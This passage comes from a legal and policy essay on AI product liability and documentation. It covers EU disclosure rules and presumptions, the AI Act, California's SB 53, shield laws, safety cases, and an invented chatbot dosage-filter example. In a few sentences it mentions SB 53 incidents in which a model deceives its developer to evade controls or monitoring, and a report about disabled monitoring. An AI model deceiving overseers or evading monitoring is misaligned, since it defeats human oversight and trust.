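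OpenAI called this "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI as saying that xAI and X had handed over no emails or texts, and nothing from the messaging apps Signal and XChat. OpenAI also wanted the court to stop employees of both companies from using self-deleting messages, according to heise online's *Court proceedings*.

These are an opponent's accusations, not findings. They also mix two complaints. Disappearing chats could explain why xAI had no Signal messages to hand over, but they don't explain the lack of emails, which normally stay on a server until someone removes them. If the emails still exist, the judge can order xAI to produce them.

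Whether xAI wrongly destroyed the chats depends mostly on when it adopted the apps and when it began considering a lawsuit. If it adopted them for security long before it considered suing, and then forgot to turn off the timer, it was careless, and a judge could order measures to make up for the loss. If managers instead told staff to move to the apps after deciding to sue, OpenAI would have good evidence that xAI intended to deprive it of the messages. Federal courts require that intent for the most severe sanctions.

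xAI could plausibly say that it wanted to protect its valuable secrets from hackers and rivals. But that would not explain a failure to save the relevant employees' messages once it was planning a lawsuit, since it could have kept copies somewhere secure.

Automatic deletion also makes intent harder to judge, because nobody chooses which messages to destroy. A court therefore has to look at why the company chose the app and left its deletion timer on. The instruction to staff may be the best surviving evidence of those reasons.

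If OpenAI is right, xAI may also have damaged its own case. As a plaintiff, xAI has to prove that OpenAI harmed competition, and messages its staff wrote at the time might have helped. Without them, it would have to rely on witnesses' memories, as Toyota did when it had no written record of its code reviews.

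## Laws that require design records and laws that shield them

Several new laws specify what AI developers must record, which leaves them less freedom to choose their words or delete their files. From December 9, 2026, European product liability rules will also penalise a maker that withholds evidence from a court. Some older American laws instead keep certain safety records from injured people so that hospitals, road agencies and pilots will continue to produce them.

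### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Each member state must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier products.

A major update can bring an older product under the new rules. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains its purpose in introductory paragraphs called recitals. According to these, a substantial change made through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as putting a new product on the market. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if it changed substantially in 2027.

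The directive's definition of a product includes software, so European judges won't have to consider whether an app is a product, as Judge Conway did in the Character.AI case. The definition applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The rules don't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, or mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. A chatbot's harmful advice is hard to classify, because the chatbot is software but the advice looks like information. The claimant's best argument relies on a recital under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm.

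Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use, which includes predictable lapses of concentration. Tesla would therefore find it hard to defend Autopilot in a European court by pointing out that the driver had stopped watching the road.

The directive doesn't require claimants to prove what the maker knew or wanted, and it provides for compensation but not punitive damages. If the robotic lawnmower that failed to detect a toddler-sized doll in 3 of 40 test runs injured a child in Europe, the manager's "ship it" would be of almost no use to the family as evidence, but the test results would be at least as useful as in California.

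Even the main defence based on knowledge doesn't depend on what the company itself knew. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of science while it sold or controlled the product. An internal report in which its engineers found the flaw would defeat this defence by showing that the defect was discoverable. A company that can still send out software updates remains in control of the product, so it can't rely only on what scientists knew at launch.

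### What happens when a company withholds its test reports

Courts in much of Europe have traditionally ordered far less disclosure than American ones. Under Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document.

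Under the recitals, the order can also cover documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds, and a judge can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. Legal privilege still applies, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises companies, warns that many member states do not extend privilege to in-house lawyers. In those states, a company in Meta's position might have had to hand over its in-house lawyers' advice on research without any argument about crime or fraud.

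Article 10 requires the claimant to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but it also provides some presumptions that make this easier. The defendant can rebut each of them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
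| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Suppose the company starts selling its mower in Germany in March 2027, and one injures a child. The family shows the court the medical records, an advertisement promising that the mower stops for obstacles, and complaints from two other owners. This evidence makes the claim plausible, so the judge orders the company to hand over its obstacle tests. If the company refuses, the judge must presume that the mower is defective unless the company proves otherwise.

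The family must still establish that the defect caused the injury. The court presumes this if the injury is typical of the defect, but when the court has presumed the defect itself because the company didn't produce evidence, there is no description of the defect. The company could argue that nobody can say which injuries are typical of it. The family would answer that it asked for tests of obstacle detection, so the court should presume a defect in obstacle detection. That answer seems right, but courts have not yet had a chance to decide the point.

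A company with good test results would be foolish to withhold them, but the penalty for withholding terrible results is weaker than it looks. Under the directive, the 3 failures in 40 runs could at most prove a defect if disclosed. Withholding them creates a presumption of a defect, which the company can still try to rebut. In California, the same records could also support punitive damages. The directive leaves other sanctions for disobeying a disclosure order to national law, so those sanctions may determine whether companies comply.

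The rule also covers only evidence the defendant has. If the company never tested the mower with a doll, it has no report to withhold. The family would then have to rely on the last presumption in the table, which suits cases like *Bookout*, where nobody could identify the bug in Toyota's software. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and don't require a claimant to explain how an AI system works. This presumption would help claimants most in countries where courts normally require a high degree of probability. An American plaintiff already wins by showing that a defect was more likely than not.

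### National laws before the deadline

In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished writing the directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed a law implementing the directive, on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had a ministry draft, but parliament's website still showed no government bill on December 4.

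Delay matters because one private party generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against another. If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, someone injured there may be left with the old rules, although judges must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ in ways that affect records. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the presumption that applies when proof is difficult. This may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids stricter or looser national rules. Finland will also use an option in the directive to keep denying companies the defence that science could not have revealed the defect. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive's disclosure rule goes beyond existing Belgian law on producing documents.

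### Laws that create records

A right to see a company's test reports is of little use if the company never wrote any. The EU AI Act addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to prepare technical documentation before selling them and to build them to log events automatically. The documentation must include the main design choices, the reasons for them, and dated test reports signed by the people responsible. Toyota and Uber had no such legal duty to write a design rationale. Article 11, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, allows the European Commission to amend the list of required contents to keep up with technical progress.

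A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties in July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems for sensitive uses such as employment, education and biometrics now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until August 2, 2028. A system in the first group that reaches the market before its deadline is mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Companies with fewer than 750 employees can use simpler documentation forms if they are below certain financial limits.

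For almost a year, European courts will apply the new liability rules without the AI Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems. This affects the burden of proof as well as which documents are available. According to the recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. But a claimant can't use that presumption against a high-risk AI system until the logging duty applies.

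Even then, providers generally have to keep the logs for only six months, while they must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, so a provider could lawfully delete the log of an accident before anyone contacts it about a claim.

American states have focused on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027.

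| Law | Records it requires | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | 72 hours |

SB 53 is about catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A framework written under it may therefore contain nothing about a single suicidal teenager. Most of its categories of reportable incident require physical injury or a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if it fell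 into the last category.

### How a promise becomes a yardstick

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for hacking skills before release, then skips the test to meet a deadline. California's attorney general can compare the promise with the developer's test records and seek a penalty of up to $1 million, without having to prove that the test was necessary or that anyone was hurt. The Midas Project took the same approach when it complained that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments.

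Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, but an injured person could still use the framework as evidence. American courts generally let jurors consider a company's own policy when deciding whether it took reasonable care, though a company that breaks its policy is not automatically negligent. In Europe, a public promise could also raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect.

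A drawback is that developers may promise less. SB 53 limits this by listing subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer measures catastrophic risk and how it would handle an incident, but a developer can cover a subject with a vague sentence. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that saved the test results behind a reassuring statement would have good evidence that this exception applies.

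Developers can choose to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), those who sign must describe in their safety frameworks who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks major risks. This would be very useful to lawyers in later disputes. The Raines have to argue about how much Sam Altman knew, but if a framework named the person responsible for a risk, a court could see whose messages to read first.

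### American laws that shield safety records

The argument for shielding records is that people will stop looking for problems if plaintiffs can read what they find. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. accepted this argument and protected the minutes of meetings where staff had reviewed a patient's death. Lawyers call this protection the *self-critical analysis privilege*.

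The self-critical analysis privilege offers weak protection. Many courts reject it entirely, and those that accept it usually require a company to show that it analysed its own conduct, that the public benefits from such analyses, that disclosure would discourage them, and that it always meant to keep this one confidential. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect the minutes of a ship's safety committee because companies already have strong reasons to hold routine safety reviews, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. A developer that writes a candid safety assessment before launch therefore can't count on keeping it from plaintiffs.

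Congress has given records in some fields stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to specialist safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain them. The protection doesn't cover medical records, so a patient can still find out what happened to her, but not what the hospital later concluded. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2017 that hospitals can't use the act to withhold incident reports that state law requires them to keep. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer could not protect a report required by SB 53 by also sending it to a confidential safety group.

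A similar law protects data that states and local governments collect to identify dangerous roads for federal safety programmes. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State wanted the county's accident records. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could not get records the county had gathered for the federal programme, but he could still get accident reports from the sheriff if the sheriff had collected them for ordinary police work. Protection depends on why an agency collected the information and who holds it, so a government cannot hide an accident report by putting a copy in a protected file.

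Aviation relies more on protection from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers and removed their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. This promise is probably more believable because NASA receives the reports, while the FAA punishes pilots.

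Airlines run their own reporting programmes too, and courts disagree about whether passengers' lawyers can see the reports. In 1997, a federal court hearing the Cali crash cases gave limited protection to reports that American Airlines pilots had filed voluntarily. In 2008, a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect such reports in a case about a Comair crash. Even in aviation, which is known for learning from its mistakes, reports filed under a promise of protection from a regulator's penalties may still have to be disclosed in a lawsuit.

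### A safe harbour for AI developers

Proposals for AI differ in whom they would protect. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies should promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test their models in good faith. Such promises would produce more evidence about dangerous models without hiding any from injured people.

Protecting developers from liability is more controversial. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield them from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use a developer's AI with clients. Developers would first have to publish a description of the model and the specification that guides its behaviour. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury claims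 if an independent body had certified their models.

The RISE Act would reward developers for publishing specifications, which at present mostly give plaintiffs something to quote. But injured people would lose claims based on ordinary carelessness, and a developer could publish an accurate description of a badly designed model. Under a certification system, a certifier that competes for developers' business may be reluctant to fail them, so the system's supporters would need to explain who would check the certifier's work.

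The case for a shield is strongest for incidents that only the developer can discover. California's use of OpenAI's report about disabled monitoring gives developers a reason not to disclose them. A shared, confidential collection of such incidents could also help other laboratories avoid repeating a failure.

Opponents can reply that OpenAI published its report without a shield, and that developers need to understand why their agents misbehave in order to sell reliable ones. The success of aviation reporting also supports a shield less than it appears to, because pilots mostly fear losing their licences, while AI companies mostly fear large damages awards and loss of trust. A broad shield would be especially harmful in AI cases because plaintiffs often have no way to learn what happened inside a developer's systems except through the developer's records.

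A narrow shield on the patient-safety model would avoid much of this problem. It would protect an analysis that a developer submits to an independent body, but not the logs, test results or messages behind it. Plaintiffs could hire experts to study the same facts, much as Elaine Herzberg's family could have hired experts without relying on the safety board's conclusions about Uber. The developer would have to choose in advance between keeping the analysis confidential and using it as evidence of good faith, because otherwise it could release its flattering analyses and hide the rest.

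Some European politicians want to extend liability instead. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI, activities that a safe harbour would protect. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

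Even if American law shielded the analysis, a court applying the new directive could order a developer that also sells in Europe to disclose it. If the developer refused, the court could presume that its product was defective.

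## Which documentation practices show good faith and which backfire

The law requires developers to keep some records and determines which records a plaintiff can see, but developers still choose most of what they write. Some of those choices help them show good faith, meaning an honest effort to find and reduce a product's dangers. Good faith matters mainly for negligence and punitive damages.

### What makes a record persuasive

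A record is evidence of good faith only if a careless or dishonest company would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of careful companies and 80 percent of careless ones publish a statement that safety comes first. A juror learns almost nothing from such a statement. Now suppose that 60 percent of careful companies have delayed a launch because of a bad test result, but only 10 percent of careless ones have. A juror who started at even odds and learns of such a delay should put the odds at six to one that the company was careful.

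Six features make a record hard for a careless company to imitate:

- The author wrote it before the injury, so she couldn't shape it to suit the lawsuit.
- It is specific. "Three failures in forty runs" can turn out to be false, but "safety reviewed" hardly can.
- It includes bad news, which a company writing for show would leave out.
- It led to a decision that cost the developer money, time or customers.
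- It matches what the developer was telling the public.
- Outsiders can check it against logs, test data or someone else's copy.

Evidence that a company accepted a cost to reduce a danger probably matters most, because a company can produce the other kinds of evidence and still ignore the danger. Ford's April 1971 report on the Pinto was early, specific and frank about prices, but it recommended a delay that saved Ford money.

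Most practices can help either side, as the table shows.

| Practice | Closest example | Use to the developer | Use to its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Tesla's 2017 steering analysis (product liability) | Tesla said it had found the hazard and added a safeguard | Tesla foresaw a bad steering command |
| Rationale with rejected alternatives | Ford's April 1971 report (product liability) | Engineers explained why they thought the fix could wait | It priced the fix at $4 to $8 |
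| Release criteria fixed in advance | Dated pass marks for GPT-4o's mental health tests, if OpenAI has them (product liability) | The standard did not move to suit the launch | Any launch below the standard is obvious |
| Written answer to dissent | Boeing's email after a 2016 meeting on MCAS (obtained by Congress) | Staff had considered the problem | They had considered almost the exact failure |
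| Recorded exceptions to policy | Uber's phone violations (no civil trial) | Uber fired nine operators | It kept nine others, against its own policy |
| Independent review | NASA's study of Toyota (government inquiry) | NASA found no electronic cause | NASA had relied on Toyota for information |
| Safety case | Uber's 2019 framework (no civil trial) | Uber had reformed | It came after the death |
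| Known risk with no follow-up | GM's ignition switch (regulatory settlement) | Almost none | GM knew of the stalling for almost a decade |
| Explanation written afterwards | OpenAI's letters about deleted books (copyright) | Little | The explanation changed |
| Joking messages | Mark Forkner's chats (fraud prosecution) | "Unknowingly" suggested an honest mistake | He seemed to despise regulators |
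| Promise not kept | OpenAI's monitoring policy, as California alleges (business practices) | Little | OpenAI thought the precaution worthwhile |
| Safety claim that tests contradict | Toyota's assurances about floor mats (fraud prosecution) | None | Toyota misled its customers |

### Hazard logs and the people responsible for them

A hazard log is a running list of the ways a product could hurt someone and what its maker is doing about each. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump whose log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The makers must show that they have reduced each risk as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British principle, a company may stop reducing a risk when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

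A log also records what the developer knew. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article on AI, argues that having safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them. It compares this to tugboat operators' duty to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever the custom of their industry. If courts accept this argument, a developer that logs a hazard and then fails to act on it may be worse off than one that never logged it.

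Closing dates largely solve this problem. An entry closed after six weeks with a software change and a passed test shows that the company was dealing with a danger, while even a well-worded entry that stayed open for nine years shows that it was not.

Naming an owner for each hazard is riskier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the risk that remains after a fix or spend more on reducing it. The owner needs enough authority to stop a launch. But if the log names a vice president, it gives plaintiffs the link to senior management that they need for punitive damages in California. A company could avoid this by assigning every hazard to a junior engineer, but then nobody named in the log could stop the launch, and a plaintiff's lawyer would point that out.

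### Alternatives, limits, objections and exceptions

A design rationale is evidence of judgement when it names the designs the engineers rejected and explains why. If it covers only the chosen design, it does little more than describe the product. Listing the rejected designs also gives the plaintiff safer alternatives to cite, but plaintiffs can usually find those themselves. For example, the experts who testified against Toyota found one in the company's own Prius.

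Fixing release criteria before seeing the results prevents developers from talking themselves into accepting a disappointing number, as people often do. Engineers of dangerous machinery often use Safety Integrity Levels, assessing a hazard and then setting a target for how much the protection must reduce the risk. Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in the capability thresholds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind set for their models, though no industry standard yet supports these as one does for cars.

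A developer that sets a limit in March, fails to meet it in April and postpones the launch has close to the best possible record. If it launches anyway, the record is very damaging. If it raises the limit in April, it needs a reason unrelated to the launch date.

Written answers to dissent are valuable partly because someone can check them. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge to a safety argument. A *rebuttal* is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a past failure of a type the engineers called impossible. An *undercutting* challenge shows only that the argument doesn't support its conclusion. If Boeing had required every answer to cite evidence, it might have caught an employee's mistaken claim that MCAS would shut down if its sensor data were faulty.

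Companies also need to record their reasons for making exceptions. If Uber had written a line on each of the nine operators it kept, saying who approved the exception and why, its leniency might have looked like judgement instead of indifference. Toyota's failure to record why it broke coding rules hurt it in the same way.

An independent reviewer who sees only selected test results can confirm that those results look good, but a careless company would also be willing to arrange such a review. The developer should therefore record what the reviewer asked for and which requests it refused.

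### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case combines such records into a single argument. British industries adopted safety cases after disasters including the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. In the United States, the best-known safety case standard for automated vehicles is the voluntary UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020. Philip Koopman, the professor who testified against Toyota, led its development.

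*Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) explains that UL 4600 requires a developer to identify hazards, argue that the vehicle avoids them, and support the argument with test results and other evidence. The standard lets the developer choose the engineering methods. According to UL, it contains no pass mark, acceptable level of risk or rules for ethical release decisions. Meeting the standard therefore proves that a company made an organised argument but does not prove that its car is safe enough.

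Outsiders may not be able to judge the safety case's argument either. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard doesn't require a developer to make its safety case public. An assessor's report states how far the company conformed to the standard but doesn't reveal the safety case's contents. A plaintiff would have to get the safety case through discovery.

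Marchant argues that complying with such standards should partly protect a company from liability, and that failing to comply should partly support the plaintiff's case. Courts in most states already treat industry standards roughly this way. In *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993), a federal appeals court held that proof of compliance tends to negate conscious disregard. Pennsylvania courts, however, don't let a maker use industry standards as a defence to strict liability, because they judge the product rather than the maker's conduct.

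Meeting industry standards does not always protect a company from punitive damages. Courts have allowed them against companies that met the standards but knew of a remaining risk and neither fixed it nor warned of it, and also where a company resisted a safer design for purely economic reasons. Marchant admits that jurors may find it hard to tell whether a company really conformed, especially since nobody yet offers outside certification for these vehicle standards. When he wrote, no maker of automated vehicles had publicly committed to any of them.

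The proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of automated commercial trucks to have a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automation, according to ULSE, the UL organisation that publishes the standard. But Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that a vehicle can reduce total risk while shifting some of it onto other people. If a truck caused fewer crashes overall but hit more cyclists, it would pass a simple test of total harm, and an injured cyclist would still have a good case.

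### Safety cases as advocacy

Critics object that a safety case is advocacy. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines it as an argument for why a system is safe, and someone asked to make that argument will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Critics also commonly complain that companies write safety cases after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much, and treat them as paperwork.

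The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave evidently faulted the quality of the work rather than the method, since he also concluded that a skilful and careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

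Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". The higher rates prove little on their own, because governments are more likely to demand safety cases from dangerous industries.

The evidence in favour of safety cases is also thin. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in a leading centre for the method, found little serious research into whether it improves safety more than other uses of the same money. The paper cites an earlier review's claim that safety cases offer a practical, robust way to establish due diligence, but describes the claims in that review as too broad to study easily. A lawyer therefore can't tell a jury that research shows companies with safety cases are more careful.

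For advanced AI, the main weakness of safety cases is their timing. Feakins and colleagues found that most safety cases proposed for these models are made after development has finished, to justify a release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that flight tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case written in the week before a launch can't show that safety influenced the model's training. It can still show good faith if the developer would have cancelled the launch had the case fallen short.

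In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt expects that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety will distort their thinking, and that a company without a good argument will very likely proceed anyway. He would rather companies write risk reports that describe incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and gaps in the evidence. Outside experts with no financial conflict would review each report and say whether the company's redactions hid anything important.

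Greenblatt also gives the best argument for safety cases, which is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. When evidence is scarce, a company that can't show its system is safe then has a reason to stop. Without that burden, the fact that nobody has shown the system is dangerous sounds like permission to continue. He agrees that the burden belongs there, but he expects developers to meet it with bad safety cases.

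A risk report has to include bad news, so in court it would usually be better evidence of good faith than a document that can leave bad news out. It would also be more useful to plaintiffs. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, notes that the report informs release decisions but doesn't automatically force one. It proposes adding a section on risks the company did not consider and why, which would help a court distinguish a danger that Anthropic judged to be small from one it overlooked.

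### Records that backfire

An explanation written after an accident has some value, because engineers need to work out what went wrong and an honest investigation may take months. It backfires when the company presents it as the reasoning behind an earlier decision. The author should date it, say that she wrote it from memory, and attach any surviving documents from the time of the decision.

Joking messages matter less than their notoriety suggests. Forkner was acquitted despite his joking messages, with help from a formal malfunction report. A company can't prevent every joke, but it can make sure that a serious record of the decision being joked about also exists. Trying to control employees' language can backfire badly, as General Motors' list of forbidden words shows.

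Public claims that contradict internal test results are much worse, because they can turn an injury case into a fraud case. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, advises companies to treat marketing as potential trial evidence, and attributes much of the $200 million punitive award in *Benavides* to Tesla's marketing. That probably overstates the marketing's role, since the judge had ruled out Elon Musk's general statements as a basis for punishment, but the advice is still sensible. A company can follow it by having the people who ran the tests approve any public claim about the results, and keeping a record of their answers.

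Defence lawyers also worry about records showing that safeguards make a product less popular. In one hypothetical case, Ulmer and colleagues describe an app whose safeguards are off by default because internal figures show that people use it less when safeguards are visible. They consider the trade-off rational from an engineering standpoint but "ominous" in a product liability case. The effect of such a record depends largely on what else the company documented.

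### One decision recorded three ways

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In testing, 0.4 percent of relevant chats contain dangerous dosage advice. The developer expects two million such chats a month, so about 8,000 would contain dangerous advice. A filter would cut the rate to 0.05 percent, or about 1,000 chats a month, but would also block 3 percent of harmless questions. If nearly all the chats are harmless, the filter would block about 60,000 harmless questions a month.

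Here are three records the developer might write.

> Record A: Dosage errors are at 0.4%. The filter fixes most of them but makes the bot annoying, and users leave when it refuses. It isn't worth adding, so we're shipping without it.

> Record B: In 20,000 test chats, 80 answers (0.4%) gave dangerous doses. At that rate, we expect about 8,000 dangerous answers a month. The filter cuts this to about 1,000 but refuses 3% of harmless questions. We are leaving the filter out because people we refuse may guess at a dose. Users will see a notice that the bot makes mistakes. The health team will build a narrower filter by 1 June.

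> Record C: On 2 March we set a limit of 0.1% for dangerous doses. The bot failed at 0.4%. With the filter it passes at 0.05%, or about 1,000 dangerous doses a month, so we will launch with the filter on. We rejected removing dosage answers entirely, because some people need them urgently. Our pharmacist objected that the filter blocks parents asking about fever medicine, so each refusal will point to the label and a poison helpline. Every dosage answer will warn that the bot sometimes gets doses dangerously wrong. The vice president for health accepts the remaining risk and will review it on 1 May.

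The developer makes the same decision about the filter in Records A and B, so comparing them shows the effect of the writing. Comparing B with C mainly shows the effect of a better decision. The table assumes that a California court treats the chatbot as a product.

| Claim | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Proves that a safer design worked, with no serious reason for rejecting it | Proves the same, with a reason that the numbers undermine | Limits the argument to the remaining 1,000 answers |
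| Failure to warn | The developer knew and planned no warning | It knew and gave a vague warning | It knew and gave a specific warning |
| Punitive damages | Good evidence for the plaintiff if a senior manager approved it | Arguable before 1 June, much worse afterwards if nothing happened | Weak evidence for the plaintiff |

On design defect, Record B is riskier for the developer than it looks. The filter would prevent 7,000 dangerous answers but cause 60,000 refusals, or between eight and nine refusals for each dangerous answer prevented. Leaving it out makes sense only if an average refusal does at least 12 percent as much harm as an average dangerous answer. That seems unlikely, because most people who are curious about a dose can read the label. The plaintiff's lawyer would show the jury this calculation. If the developer had done it first, it might have chosen differently, which is a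 good reason to write such records even if no court reads them.

Record C doesn't guarantee that the developer will win. Under the consumer-expectation test, a jury could decide that ordinary people don't expect a chatbot to ever recommend a dangerous dose. Koopman and Widen's point about shifting risk also applies, because the filter protects most users but leaves some worried parents without an answer. Record C at least shows that someone noticed this and acted on it.

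The failure-to-warn claim depends heavily on the warning's wording. A notice that the bot "makes mistakes" could refer only to spelling errors. The warning in Record C identifies the danger, although a plaintiff could still argue that it should have included the error rate.

On punitive damages, Record A shows that the developer knew of a danger to health and dismissed it because refusals annoyed users. According to Marchant, even a company that meets industry standards can lose if it resisted a safer design for purely economic reasons, and the developer's reason was close to that. The record's brevity doesn't protect the developer, because the test results still exist. The developer's lawyers could say that 0.4 percent is a low rate, but the plaintiff would reply that it meant 8,000 dangerous answers a month.

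Record B gives a safety reason, so a jury could find that the developer made an honest mistake. The plaintiff would ask what evidence the developer had that people guess when a chatbot refuses them. The record's deadline matters even more than its reason. If a user is injured on 10 May, the developer can say that it was working on a better filter. If the injury happens on 10 August and nobody has started that work, the record is written proof that the developer knew the problem needed fixing.

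Record C could still include more detail about uncertainty. The 0.05 percent rate is based on only 10 dangerous answers in 20,000 test chats, and chance could easily produce that result if the true figure were anywhere from about 500 to 1,800 a month. Including this range would have strengthened the record, because even the upper end is just below the limit of 0.1 percent.

### Whether writing less is safer

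Some lawyers would prefer a fourth version, in which the developer discusses the filter by phone and writes nothing. They have some reason to, since mock jurors punish companies for written analyses and a log of unsolved problems is very useful to a plaintiff. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He finds this especially worrying because society depends on them to discover those risks.

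But not writing things down protects a company less than it seems to. The developer in the example would still have its test results, and the injured user would have the chat. Employees can testify about what they heard, as a former executive did against Ford. The developer would also have only memories to justify its design.

The law may become harder on developers with no records. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model malfunctions in an obvious way, such as by encouraging a user's suicide, a jury should be able to infer negligence without further proof. He also considers a stronger version in which the developer must prove it was careful. Under either rule, a developer without records would have little evidence to offer in its defense.

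*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation of testing and safety measures is already the accepted practice for developers of advanced models. If courts agreed, missing records would themselves be evidence of carelessness. But the argument relies partly on voluntary commitments, and a developer could reply that a promise to work towards sharing information is not a promise to document every decision.

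A company that finds a serious danger and has already decided to do nothing about it may still benefit from writing less, since no documentation practice makes that decision look good. The record is more likely to help a company that is willing to act on what it finds, provided the company keeps it up to date. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability rules can fully remove the incentive to avoid looking for dangers, and he wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate.

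### The cases that never reach court

Nearly all the evidence about these practices comes from products that hurt someone or tests that went wrong, which can make a good practice look useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 products have careful hazard logs and 500 don't. Ten of the products with logs cause a serious injury, compared with 30 of those without. Every injured person sues, and the companies lose half the cases in each group. A lawyer who reads only the verdicts would see a 50 percent loss rate in both groups and conclude that logs make no difference, although the products with logs caused a third as many injuries.

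The bias can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Lawyers found crude messages at Boeing because they searched Boeing's messages. If most engineering teams make similar jokes, the messages are very weak evidence of why the 737 MAX crashed.

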